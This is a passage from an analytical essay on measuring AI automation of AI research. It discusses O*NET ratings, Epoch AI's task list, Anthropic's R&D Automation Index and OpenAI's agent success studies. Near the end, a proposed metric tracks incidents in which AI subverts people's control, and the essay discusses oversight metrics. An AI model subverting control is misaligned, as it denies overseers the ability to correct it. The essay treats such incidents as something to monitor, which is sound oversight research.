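Their own index is meant to fix this. A scheduled job rates the tasks, publishes a dated release and keeps the earlier ones, so anyone can compare two releases task by task. To save effort, the models rate a task again only if the five most relevant passages of news and research about it have changed. The people who run O*NET may do something similar, since Putka and colleagues include a plan for updating AI ratings in their proposals for official indices.

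Even frequent ratings can produce an unreliable trend if the rating method changes. Mouchel and colleagues caution that any difference between their labels and those of 2023 reflects the combined effect of a new rubric, new rating models and new instructions. A change in the score could therefore come from the measurement rather than from AI. The simplest safeguard would be to run the old and new methods side by side for at least one release, to show how much of a jump comes from the switch.

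The task list is harder to keep current. An apparently older copy of the O*NET profile lists its first seven tasks in exactly the same words as today's, though in a different order. These statements hardly go out of date because they are so general, but that also makes them less informative. A specific list would go out of date much faster. Someone who wrote experiment code in 2023 may now spend the day supervising agents that write it, and a specific list from 2023 would have no entry for that. Adding one would make the list accurate, but the scores from before and after the change would then cover different work. Anyone tracking a fast-changing job has this problem to some extent, even without O*NET.

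### A few thousand people in a crowd

O*NET describes occupations without distinguishing between employers, so the same fifteen task statements apply to research scientists in education, whose median pay is $88,700, and to those in the information sector, whose median pay is $219,620. Raters also picture a worker of average expertise, who is unlikely to have access to a frontier company's unreleased models or its supply of chips.

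Even a perfect survey of the whole occupation would barely show a change at the frontier. Suppose 5,000 of the 40,300 research scientists work at frontier companies, and AI's share of their work rises from 20% to 80% while everyone else's stays at 20%. The occupation's average rises to only 27%. If the same 5,000 people are spread across research scientists, data scientists and software developers, the average across all three occupations rises by less than 0.2 percentage points.

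Public usage data do not isolate AI researchers either. In Anthropic's Economic Index, the task statement about mathematical models accounts for 75.5% of the Claude use that matches research scientists' tasks. Singulariki's *Evaluate project plans and proposals to assess feasibility issues* puts the share of all AI use in the index that goes to evaluating project plans at 0.003%. But the most common way of using Claude for the modelling task was to ask for an explanation or a lesson, and only 27% of the use matched to the broadest task, analysing problems, was for work. Much of the use matched to research scientists' tasks may well come from students, so these figures are weak evidence that AI does the modelling while people keep the judgement.

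This problem has no good solution within O*NET. The direct fix would be a separate occupation for frontier AI researchers, but O*NET would have to survey a few thousand people at a handful of companies, which could decline to take part. More realistically, the companies could sort their own staff's AI use by task, as they already do with their customers' conversations. That would produce the right data, but outsiders would depend on the companies to publish them.

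### O*NET as a common reference

Because of these problems, the 2023 score cannot measure how close AI is to automating AI research. But O*NET is public, unlike a company's internal figures, so anybody can check or dispute a label, recalculate a score with other weights, or repeat the whole exercise. Mouchel and colleagues, for example, re-rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs with seven freely available models, each small enough to run on a single high-end chip.

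The taxonomy also covers the whole economy, so its descriptions of work apply both inside and outside AI companies. If a frontier company reports that AI has doubled its engineers' output, checking whether that gain is unusual requires such shared descriptions. If software developers elsewhere have gained just as much on the same activities, the likely explanation is that everybody has better coding tools. If the gains are much larger inside the company, its unreleased models or its way of working may be responsible.

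Many organisations already use these descriptions. Anthropic matches Claude conversations to O*NET tasks, Microsoft matches Copilot conversations to O*NET activities, and OpenAI includes O*NET activity categories in its usage data. BLS could combine its five sources into categories for 831 occupations because all five could be matched to one set of occupations. Putka and colleagues also want official AI indices to rely as little as possible on outside data, which companies may stop maintaining. Reducing that risk is a serious advantage for a series that is supposed to run for decades.

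A detailed list of AI research tasks could keep these advantages if it linked each task to one of O*NET's broader activities. Choosing which training runs to start, for instance, would fit under "Evaluate project designs to determine adequacy or feasibility". Researchers could then closely track how AI changes that decision at a frontier company, and still compare this with changes to similar decisions in other occupations.

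## What does a task list made for AI research contain?

Epoch AI's list divides the work of a frontier AI company into six categories, then subcategories, then more than sixty tasks. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI compiled the list with Joe Kwon, who researches catastrophic risks from AI, using published literature and their own brainstorming. They published it in June 2026 as a short post with a longer companion document that describes the tasks, gives examples and rates how far AI already automates each one. Epoch AI ran the post in its newsletter for more opinionated pieces, which do not necessarily represent the institute's views.

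### Six categories

The categories roughly follow the stages of a research project, and each has its own inputs and outputs. OpenAI has since used the list to sort its researchers' use of coding agents, and it sums up each category in a line. The table pairs each summary with an example from the arithmetic project described earlier.

| Category | What it covers | Input in the arithmetic project | Output |
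|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | A model that fails at long calculations, and a month's computing time | A choice to test the shortage of examples |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | That choice | A plan to train two models and compare them |
| Build | Code and datasets | The plan | A program that writes worked examples, and the corrected examples |
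| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | The code, the data and the test problems | Two trained models and their scores |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, other people's work | The scores | The finding that half of the gain comes from familiar-looking problems |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The finding | A memo recommending a larger trial |

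The memo goes to the research lead, whose decision about chips belongs under Decide again.

Epoch AI divides "Run" into monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping models available to the public. A company could automate all of the third part and save a lot of money without getting its next model much sooner. The list covers the whole workflow of a frontier company, including some work that has little to do with discovery.

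### Monitoring a training run

Monitoring runs means watching training and evaluation in progress, catching problems, and getting the run working properly again. In the arithmetic project, someone did this when they noticed the instability on the third day and had to decide whether to restart from a saved copy.

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a set of interviews that Epoch AI published two years before the list, gives examples of this work: checking logs to see how training is going, detecting faults in the computer cluster, and resolving errors.

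Epoch AI rates every task from 0 to 5. The table lists the rating labels with shortened definitions, and the last column illustrates them with invented examples based on the unstable run.

| Rating | Definition | Watching the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer watches the charts alone |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but changes neither how the work is done nor who does it | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
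| 2, assists | AI meaningfully speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the night's logs, and she checks the summary and looks for the fault |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | AI traces the fault to a bad batch of data, and she decides what to do about it |
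| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | Asked to keep the run healthy, AI finds the fault and prepares a restart for her approval |
| 5, autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | AI restarts the run, and she reads about it in the morning |

The steps between ratings are not equally valuable. Owen's participants thought monitoring was one of the easier jobs to automate, because it is often repetitive, but were unsure whether automating only part of it would help. At level 3 the engineer still has to be available all night. Automation saves most of her time only at the top of the scale, where a mistake by the AI could also waste days of computing.

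Average ratings are misleading because a company with one task at 5 and another at 1 has the same average as a company with both at 3, even though people in the first company have almost stopped doing one of the tasks. Counting the tasks at or above a chosen level avoids this problem. Anthropic, which has adopted the scale for its own research, reports its results this way, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026).

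The scale also sets no standard of quality, whereas the halving test of 2023 required the result to be as good as a person's. Under a literal reading of the scale, a task that AI does alone but badly would rate 5. A company would probably not leave such a task to AI for long, so the missing standard matters more when people outside the company assign the ratings.

### Where to split a task

Epoch AI set the list's level of detail by splitting any task whose parts AI would plausibly take over at very different times. For the unstable run, this would separate noticing a fault, which simple alarm software can partly do, from deciding whether to throw away a day of training.

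Epoch AI also tried to use narrower entries for tasks that require research taste, because people disagree about how well AI can do them. Its example is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training. Narrower entries would give an optimist and a sceptic specific choices to check, whereas with a single entry for "choosing research directions" they could argue without finding out which choices they disagree about.

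Epoch AI decided against organising the tasks by stage of model development. The stages run from pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data, through post-training to inference, when the finished model answers users. Tasks such as writing code for experiments would appear under several stages, and others would fit none, partly because real training is much messier than this sequence. Epoch AI does not rule out that somebody could make the arrangement work.

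These rules make individual entries more informative, but they also affect the number most people will want from the list, the share of tasks that AI has automated. Suppose a list has eight tasks that involve running experiments, all automated, and two that involve judgement, neither automated. The share is 80%. Splitting the two judgement tasks into six lowers it to 57%, although AI has not changed. Epoch AI acknowledges that other levels of detail are possible, so there is no single correct share. A series of shares from one fixed list can still show a trend, but the share for any one year is hard to interpret without seeing the list.

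The splitting rule also requires guessing which parts of a task AI will take over early. Some guesses will be wrong, and the list will then need new splits. Whoever maintains it should recalculate the earlier ratings to match.

### Eight interviews in 2024

Epoch AI says earlier work inspired its six categories. Owen, whom Epoch AI thanks in its post for feedback, had already arrived at a similar division. He interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for about an hour each, with funding from the UK's AI Safety Institute. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up.

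Their descriptions fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other work. Owen broke the first four into eight narrower tasks and summarised how easy each seemed to automate. The last column of the table approximately matches the 2026 list.

| Task in the interviews | Ease of automation | Closest category in 2026 |
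|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Harder | Decide |
| Detailed planning of experiments | Unclear | Decide or Design |
| Building a first version | Easier | Build |
| Making an existing system more efficient | Unclear | Build |
| Debugging | Easier | Build |
| Organising training across many machines | Unclear | Run |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | Run |
| Analysing results | Harder | Analyze |

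The interviews also show how much a list depends on who describes the job. Only two participants described running experiments as a distinct kind of work, but it was a large part of their jobs. One kept a big spreadsheet of planned training jobs and when each should run. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned this work. A list based only on interviews with academics might have left out most of this category.

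Participants broadly agreed on which tasks were hard, and all expected planning and analysis to take longer to automate than coding and debugging. They disagreed about how soon AI would do the easier tasks. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. After only two years, OpenAI's "research intern" already comes close to what the two most optimistic participants described.

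### Which tests would matter?

Owen showed the participants two proposed tests for AI agents. In one, the agent had to change a language model's attention mechanism so that it compares only some of the words in the input with each other, then retrain and evaluate the model. In the other, the agent had to fix a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips.

Five of the eight thought that an agent that could run well-defined experiments like the first test would significantly accelerate AI research, and six thought the same of an agent that could debug. One said it would automate 60% of their time. Another estimated that automating the kind of work in the first test would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

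The two participants who were most pessimistic about automation also doubted that passing these tests would mean much. Owen points out that they may have expected the same improvements in AI as everyone else and disagreed only about how useful those improvements would be. More test results would not settle that disagreement. Toner and colleagues similarly conclude that, across the field, new data on automation may not reconcile people who expect an intelligence explosion with people who expect a plateau, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. Toner and colleagues still think better indicators are worth having.

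When asked how they would detect AI speeding up research, five participants preferred to measure how much more productive AI tools make researchers. Three worried that tests of agents working alone would not track what happens in practice. But one participant who was sceptical about near-term automation thought agents could be decisive in a sudden acceleration, because a tool that helps a researcher adds at most 20 to 50%, a limit that does not apply to a system that replaces the researcher.

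One participant also proposed splitting the attention test into perhaps fifteen steps and scoring each separately, so that an agent could get credit for writing the code even if it chose poor settings for the experiment. Another wanted to first record how researchers spend their time, and then decide what to test. Epoch AI's 2026 list later provided the finer steps, but it does not say how many hours each takes.

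### A task list for all of science

In September 2026, Google published results based on a much broader list, a taxonomy of tasks in subfields across the sciences developed by the research group MIT FutureTech. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, matched three kinds of data to the taxonomy: 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of specialised AI models, and a survey of scientists. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that the inventory had 2,690 models and the survey 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

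Having several sources matters because chat records alone would not have covered scientists' use of specialised models. Scientists mostly use language models for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions and for generating or classifying data.

Google's project therefore has evidence of use that Epoch AI's first version lacks. But Google's taxonomy has to serve both protein researchers and weather forecasters, while Epoch AI can list the problems of a single training cluster as separate entries. A list should also include tasks that people don't usually think of as discovery, such as reading and writing. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT and found that these two tasks accounted for more than half of the average person's scientific messages. Both fit in Epoch AI's list, under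 Analyze and Communicate.

### Ratings from outside the companies

The list's most obvious weakness is that Epoch AI assigned the ratings itself. It calls them "quite subjective" and suggests that internal benchmarks could do better. Epoch AI also has to judge from outside the companies, which use models they have not released. A rating of 1 could therefore mean that AI is bad at a task, or that it is good at the task and Epoch AI does not know.

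Ratings of this kind have a poor record as forecasts. Owen notes that earlier methods, which rated the features of tasks or matched tasks to patents, explain perhaps 1 to 10% of the changes in hiring and wages during past waves of automation. Epoch AI's ratings are easier to check because they describe the present. For example, anyone with access to a company's records could check who restarted a sample of training runs.

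Epoch AI wants others to use the list. For example, researchers could report how much AI speeds them up on each task, or a company could sort its records of AI use into entries such as "deciding what experiment to run next". Companies could also use the entries in model cards, the documents they publish about new models, so that readers could compare the cards. For these purposes, the task descriptions matter more than the authors' scores. Epoch AI adds that even with a perfect list, somebody would still have to find out how AI performs on each task.

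### Tasks that depend on each other

A list presents tasks as separate items, but Owen's participants described research as loops within loops. A researcher testing an idea may get an unexpected result, form a hypothesis about its cause and design a small experiment to check it. A list might put this whole research cycle under "debugging". A rater who is thinking of simple bugs will give that task a much higher score than one who is thinking of the whole cycle.

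Automating one task can also make another harder. Two participants said that researchers may need to know the details of an implementation to understand the results. One thought that doing good research on something new included writing the code yourself and keeping track of every decision. If so, a company could raise its rating for Build while making its researchers worse at Analyze. If the tasks are rated separately, the gain would show up immediately, but the loss would show up late or not at all.

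Codreanu and colleagues found signs of a different interaction across the sciences. Researchers reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but also that they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spent much time verifying AI's output. Part of that backlog comes from laboratory work, so it may not carry over to AI research. Most AI experiments run on computers, though researchers still have to wait for chips.

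Epoch AI acknowledges that turning its ratings into a trend worth extrapolating would be tricky, because nobody knows which tasks AI must take over to start an intelligence explosion. It says the explosion could begin well before AI can do every task, since AI would already be helping a great deal by then. Epoch AI intends the list as one more signal alongside benchmarks and time horizons. The interactions between tasks don't refute this modest claim, but they count against treating 90% of tasks automated as 90% of the way to automated research.

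### Research that stops resembling human work

Some tasks may disappear instead of being automated. Epoch AI's example is writing a memo that summarises the key findings, which AI systems might not need if they can communicate in other ways. If six of sixty tasks become unnecessary but stay on the list at their old ratings, the automated share cannot exceed 90%, even when people no longer do any of the work. New tasks may also appear. Epoch AI's answer is to keep adding tasks, sharpening descriptions and repeating the ratings.

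A deeper version of the objection is that AI may make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all. Epoch AI accepts that a list of human tasks "would completely miss the action" in that case, and that its categories would at least need updating. In the arithmetic project, the researcher could run only one proper test and had to choose between two explanations. A large group of AI agents might instead try thousands of tiny changes to the training data, keep whatever raised the score, and never state a hypothesis. Raters looking for someone forming and testing explanations would find little of it, and could conclude that AI had not yet automated the hardest part of research.

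The objection is stronger against the sixty tasks than against the six categories. Even the agents in this example would have limited chips, so something would have to decide which changes to try, run them and tell a real improvement from a lucky score. Deciding, running and analysing would remain in some form, while Communicate could shrink to almost nothing. A list revised every few months could track a gradual shift, but the first sign of a sudden one would probably be models improving faster than the ratings suggested.

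## What do AI companies find when they rate their own research work?

By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both applied parts of Epoch AI's work to their own researchers. Anthropic used the 0-to-5 scale with its own, much longer list of tasks. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into the six categories and separately measured how often the agents succeed. Both companies could use internal records that Epoch AI did not have when it assigned its ratings.

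### Anthropic's index

Anthropic calls its measure the R&D Automation Index. To find out what its researchers do, the company first sampled 20% of staff for each week of July 2026 and identified about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped these into a tree of 542 nodes, of which 378 are the narrowest categories, according to IT之家. In an invented example, a branch of such a tree might run from "evaluate models" to "check test results" to "look for test questions that also appear in the training data".

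Anthropic then froze the list so that ratings for different months would cover the same tasks. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned each kind of task a level on Epoch AI's scale.

Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading (level 4) means working from high-level requests under a person's supervision. Claude did none of the measured work autonomously (level 5), but more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Anthropic could therefore have reported that AI had automated none of its research, about a quarter of it or nearly all of it, depending on which levels it counted as automation.

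These figures also imply that roughly two thirds of the work was at level 3, under close human direction. Because so much work was just one level below the work counted in the 26%, that share could double without Claude becoming nearly twice as capable. The rise since February may partly reflect many similar tasks reaching level 4 within a few months.

The index is a large improvement on Anthropic's earlier evidence. In its February risk report, the company based its judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) reviewed that section and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The index's basket of 15,000 tasks solves the sample size problem, and asking about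 one kind of task at a time solves much of the problem of coarse questions.

A task can enter the basket only if it leaves a record. In the arithmetic project, the engineer's repair of the faulty program would appear in the code history, with a message explaining it. The researcher's suspicion that a score was implausibly high might appear as one line in Slack, and an idea she considered and dropped would not appear at all. The basket therefore probably contains too little judgement and too much engineering. If Claude leads a smaller share of the judgement than of the engineering, 26% is too high. Anthropic could check this by asking some of the sampled staff to keep a diary for a week and comparing the diaries with the tasks that Claude found in the records.

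### Can Claude judge its own contribution?

Anthropic tested Claude's ratings by having staff rate tasks too. Claude and a staff member chose the same level 59% of the time, while two staff members did so 35% of the time. Claude and staff were within one level of each other 97% of the time.

The 97% agreement within one level means little, because nearly all the ratings fall on two or three neighbouring levels. Suppose that 65% of ratings are at level 3, 26% at level 4 and 9% at level 2, which fits the published results. Two raters who assigned levels at random in those proportions would be within one level of each other about 95% of the time and agree exactly about half the time. The 59% exact agreement in Anthropic's test is not far above that, though the comparison is rough because the tasks in the test may have had a different mix of levels.

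An error of one level can also change the result a great deal. If Claude had rated every task one level too high, all its ratings would be within one level of the truth, but the true share of work that Claude leads would be zero. The exact agreement of 59% makes such a uniform error unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller bias among tasks on the border between levels 3 and 4, which determine the headline figure.

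Claude agreed with the staff more often than they agreed with each other, but this does not show that it is a better judge. If staff gave half of the tasks a 3, a quarter a 2 and a quarter a 4, more or less at random, two of them would agree 37.5% of the time. A judge that gave every task a 3 without looking at it would agree with them 50% of the time and would always be within one level. Claude did more than this, since it rated a quarter of the work at level 4. A more useful test would report how often staff also choose level 4 for the tasks Claude rates at level 4.

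The low agreement among staff may also reflect differences in how they do the same kind of task. One engineer might hand it to Claude in a single request, while another writes most of the code herself. Both ratings would be correct, and the task would have no single level. For such tasks, publishing the spread of ratings would be more informative than publishing one level.

When Claude rates its own work, it may see its contribution more clearly than a person's. Agents leave long logs of everything they do, while a researcher may redirect a week of work with a six-word message. A judge that reads both could easily credit the agent with most of the project. People are biased too, and METR's criticism of the February survey suggests that asking staff would not be better. The most convincing check would be to trace a sample of level 4 tasks through the logs and find out who set the goal, who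 noticed the mistakes, and what would have happened without the person.

Anthropic will also replace the judge as it releases new models, which could change the index even if nobody worked differently, just as new rating models can change exposure scores. If the company keeps the records, it can have the new judge rate the old months again to separate the effect of changing the judge from changes in how people work.

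### What OpenAI's agents were doing in September

OpenAI's September study covers everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. By mid-August, the median person there used more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The agents' combined running time was less than the total hours people worked until June, but by mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

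OpenAI's figure of 3.1 measures running time, though Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of research output for each day that human researchers work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the company has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the science. An agent can spend a day retrying a fix that does not work, and four agents can spend a day on the same problem so that a researcher can keep the best answer.

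OpenAI sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories and counted the tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, in each. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

The last finding fits OpenAI's statement that people still choose the direction of research, but it is weak evidence because planning takes few words. An agent that writes 50,000 lines of code on a person's instructions produces far more tokens than one that recommends, in a paragraph, that the team abandon the project. If researchers began following such recommendations, the token chart would hardly change. Growth in coding tokens, meanwhile, may partly reflect longer programs or more failed attempts.

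OpenAI has better evidence for technical help, because it can observe changes in researchers' behaviour. Several teams held office hours where researchers could bring experiments that did not work. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI does not know of another human-run channel that took over the questions. This evidence does not rely on an AI judge or a weighting scheme, but it could mislead if the agents' answers are poor, since a researcher who gets a convincing but wrong answer also stays away from office hours.

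The study also reports that in August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that this number rose along with use of its coding agent, Codex, but that its computing power also grew significantly. More computing power would allow more experiments even if the agents had contributed nothing.

### How often the agents succeed

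OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose across the groups. But agents still needed considerable steering, especially on harder work. Over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

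These figures show how much direction the agents needed even on tasks of less than a day. They are consistent with OpenAI's announcement that it has an automated research intern, because OpenAI defines such an intern as working under human direction.

The success rates cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. Suppose that 100 tasks include 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 unclear cases. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. It would probably be in the lower half of that range if researchers tend to abandon a task without comment when the agent makes no progress.

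The omission also means that the measured success rates mostly describe work that someone can check soon afterwards, such as writing code that has tests or restarting a training run. A suggestion about which experiment to run next may take weeks to prove right or wrong, and if the team ignores it, nobody will find out whether it was right.

OpenAI published a second study, *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates, which count only the tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

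| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The November standard is stricter than September's, which allowed a success to include human help. If people stepped in during half of all successful tasks, a 60% success rate by the September definition would be 30% by the November one. Someone who plotted both sets of figures on one chart could wrongly conclude that the agents had become worse.

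The November figures show a large improvement, measured by the same standard throughout. The share of tasks that agents completed without help rose by about as many percentage points for longer tasks as for shorter ones. That was a much larger proportional gain for the longer tasks, where the share nearly tripled between March and October. Even then, agents failed or needed help with more than half of the shorter tasks and nearly two thirds of the longer ones.

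The agents' success varied by type of work, as the study's title indicates. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the agents as good at watching tests and shaky at writing core code. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected both monitoring and much of coding to be among the easier tasks to automate. They were right about monitoring, but coding is evidently too broad a category for one forecast. A single success rate for everything under "Build" would have hidden this variation, which is a good argument for using Epoch AI's narrower tasks.

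The 79% rate is also hard to interpret, because most checks on a healthy training run should find nothing wrong. If one check in ten involves a real fault, an agent that always reports a healthy run will be right 90% of the time without ever detecting a fault. The rate would be much more informative if OpenAI reported it separately for checks with and without a fault.

### The tasks researchers choose to hand over

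The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specifies that the 46% applies to delegated research tasks. Researchers gave agents tasks that seemed worth describing and checking, rather than a random sample of their work, and presumably kept for themselves many that they expected an agent to fail. The success rate on all two-to-four-hour research tasks is therefore probably below 46%.

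This selection can distort the trend in either direction. As agents improve, researchers may trust them with harder tasks, which would make the success rate rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Researchers also learn to write clearer requests and avoid tasks that went badly, which makes the rate rise faster than ability. OpenAI reports that researchers are delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, which suggests that the first effect is real. Grouping tasks by length removes part of that effect, but two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty.

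OpenAI could measure the selection directly by having agents attempt a random sample of the tasks that researchers kept for themselves. That would take money and some of the researchers' time, but the amounts look small for a company where, according to Udinmwen, some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on agents.

None of these percentages is comparable with Anthropic's 26%. Anthropic rated how much of its work Claude leads, whether or not a person has to correct it along the way. OpenAI measured how often an agent finishes a task alone once someone has delegated it. A company where researchers delegate only one task in ten could report a 90% success rate while AI leads less than a tenth of the work. The two companies also used different parts of the same list, so an outsider cannot tell which has automated more.

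### One team with three automated shares

Campbell's headline phrase "26 percent of its AI R&D work" doesn't specify how the work is measured, and each of the obvious measures gives a different result. The table describes an invented team's work in July. The hours are the time skilled people would need to do all the tasks of each kind without AI.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Human hours | Agent tokens (millions) | Does AI lead? |
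|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix faulty code | 50 | 100 | 700 | Yes |
| Check training runs | 30 | 60 | 200 | Yes |
| Interpret results | 15 | 120 | 90 | No |
| Decide which experiments to run | 5 | 120 | 10 | No |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | |

AI leads 80 of the 100 tasks, so the automated share is 80% by count. It is 40% by human hours (160 of 400) and 90% by tokens (900 of 1,000). All three figures are correct and describe the same AI, but they weight the tasks differently.

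A count of tasks depends on how finely someone has divided the work. Fifty small repairs count for more than five decisions, even if each decision takes a researcher three days. Epoch AI's list has the same problem.

Tokens are the worst weights for estimating what share of research agents do, because an activity that people carry out entirely by themselves uses no agent tokens and so gets no weight. Token counts can measure how agents divide their effort, which is what OpenAI used them for.

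Human hours are the most sensible of the three, provided they are the hours people would need without AI. If the team used the hours people actually spend, a task's weight would shrink as AI took over more of it, and the average could stay low while most of the old work disappeared. For example, if people now spend 10 hours a month supervising the repairs and checks, and the same 240 hours as before on results and decisions, the tasks that AI leads make up 4% of human working time. OpenAI describes the same process when it warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

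The hours a task would take without AI are an estimate, though, and the estimate will become less reliable as fewer people remember doing the work by hand. Like the weights for O*NET tasks, these hours also don't measure how much a task contributes to the result. A company that publishes an automated share should therefore calculate it with at least two sets of weights and publish both figures. If the shares are close, the choice of weights matters less.

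### A basket frozen in July

Anthropic's frozen basket prevents changes in what staff work on from moving the index. If the company drew a new basket every month, the index could rise even if AI had not improved, because staff had moved on to work that AI was already good at. Statisticians who measure inflation compare prices for a fixed basket of goods for the same reason.

A fixed basket of tasks still has to come from some month, and the choice of month affects the comparison. Suppose that in February the invented team did 60 repairs, 10 checks on training runs, 20 interpretations and 10 decisions, and that AI led only the checks. By July, AI also led the repairs, and the team did 30 checks. If we count tasks, we can compare the two months in three ways.

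| Basket | February | July | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each month's own tasks | 10% | 80% | 70 |
| February's tasks for both months | 10% | 70% | 60 |
| July's tasks for both months | 30% | 80% | 50 |

The July basket shows the smallest rise here because it gives extra weight to checks, which AI already led in February. Anthropic's own February figure was below 1%, so this effect cannot have been large in its results.

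New kinds of work have the opposite effect. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a frontier company said he was using AI tools to generate about a thousand environments for training models, far more than he could have made himself. Suppose the invented team also starts making training environments, 100 in July, all led by AI. The July basket now has 200 tasks, and AI leads 180, or 90%. The team made no environments in February. If it gives that work a zero for February, AI's share for that month falls to 15% and the rise becomes 75 points, although part of the rise comes from work the team would never have done without AI. The team could also leave the new work out of the comparison, but the index would then omit one of the main ways in which AI changes research.

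The basket leaves out work that people had stopped doing by July. If AI took over a routine task so completely in the spring that nobody mentions it any more, the July records may not include it. The index would then miss one of the clearest cases of automation.

The problem will grow over time. By the summer of 2027, Claude might lead nearly everything in the basket while staff work mostly on tasks that did not exist in 2026. The index would be nearly saturated, showing that AI can run Anthropic's research as it was in July 2026. That would be important, but it would not mean that AI was running Anthropic's current research. Price statisticians deal with this problem by regularly introducing a new basket. For the month they switch, they calculate the index with both the old and new baskets. Anthropic could do the same, and would need to publish both figures so that readers could see how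 much of a change came from the new basket.

### A wider set of measurements

No single index can avoid all these problems, so Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics and recommend using them together. They ask companies, governments and outside organisations to prioritise the eleven that now get too little attention.

| What it would help to show | Metric |
|---|---|
| Whether AI could do the work | Scores on tests of AI research skills |
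| | Randomised trials that compare people and AI |
| How far people use AI in practice | Staff surveys about AI's effect on their productivity |
| | AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| | How researchers divide their time |
| How the organisation changes | Number of researchers |
| | How the company distributes its computing power |
| | Share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour |
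| | Lists of what AI systems have permission to do |
| Whether oversight works | Reviews that look back at how well oversight performed |
| | Incidents in which AI subverts people's control |

The capital share usefully complements a task index because it requires no ratings. As agents replace labour, a company should spend more of its research budget on computing power and less on salaries. But a company that buys more chips for larger training runs would show the same pattern. The number of researchers helps to separate the two explanations, since a company that is only buying chips has no reason to stop hiring.

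The oversight metrics can reveal problems that neither company's automated share can show. Chan and colleagues describe a company where AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in AI's work. Either change alone might be harmless, but together they would be a reason for serious concern. An index like Anthropic's would rise in such a company, just as it would in one where the agents had become more reliable.

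Some of the data already exist. OpenAI's November study covers how researchers allocate their time, what they think of AI, and the cost of agents relative to human labour, which is close to a capital share. Anthropic publishes how it divides its computing power between AI development and safety research. It adds that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the split does not show how much effort the company puts into safety.

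OpenAI's September study gives another example of figures on computing power that are easy to misread. In August, new security restrictions cut the chips allocated to experiments on its Astra models by 59.2% within a week. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. An outsider who saw only the Astra figure would think research had slowed dramatically, but the total across these workloads had hardly changed.

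### Who can check the figures?

Readers outside Anthropic can check whether the published index uses a sensible scale and whether its figures are consistent with each other, but they cannot verify the individual ratings because the 15,000 tasks come from private messages and records. The same is true of OpenAI's success rates.

It is unclear whether a company would want to overstate or understate how much of its research AI does. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during the same weeks that outsiders examined its pace of research. A high share of AI work may please investors but alarm regulators. A company's preference could also change partway through a series of ratings.

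Giving independent evaluators access is the obvious remedy, and METR's October assessment of Anthropic's pace shows how this can work. METR used internal data covering about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although the AI companies it works with give it access to their models. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

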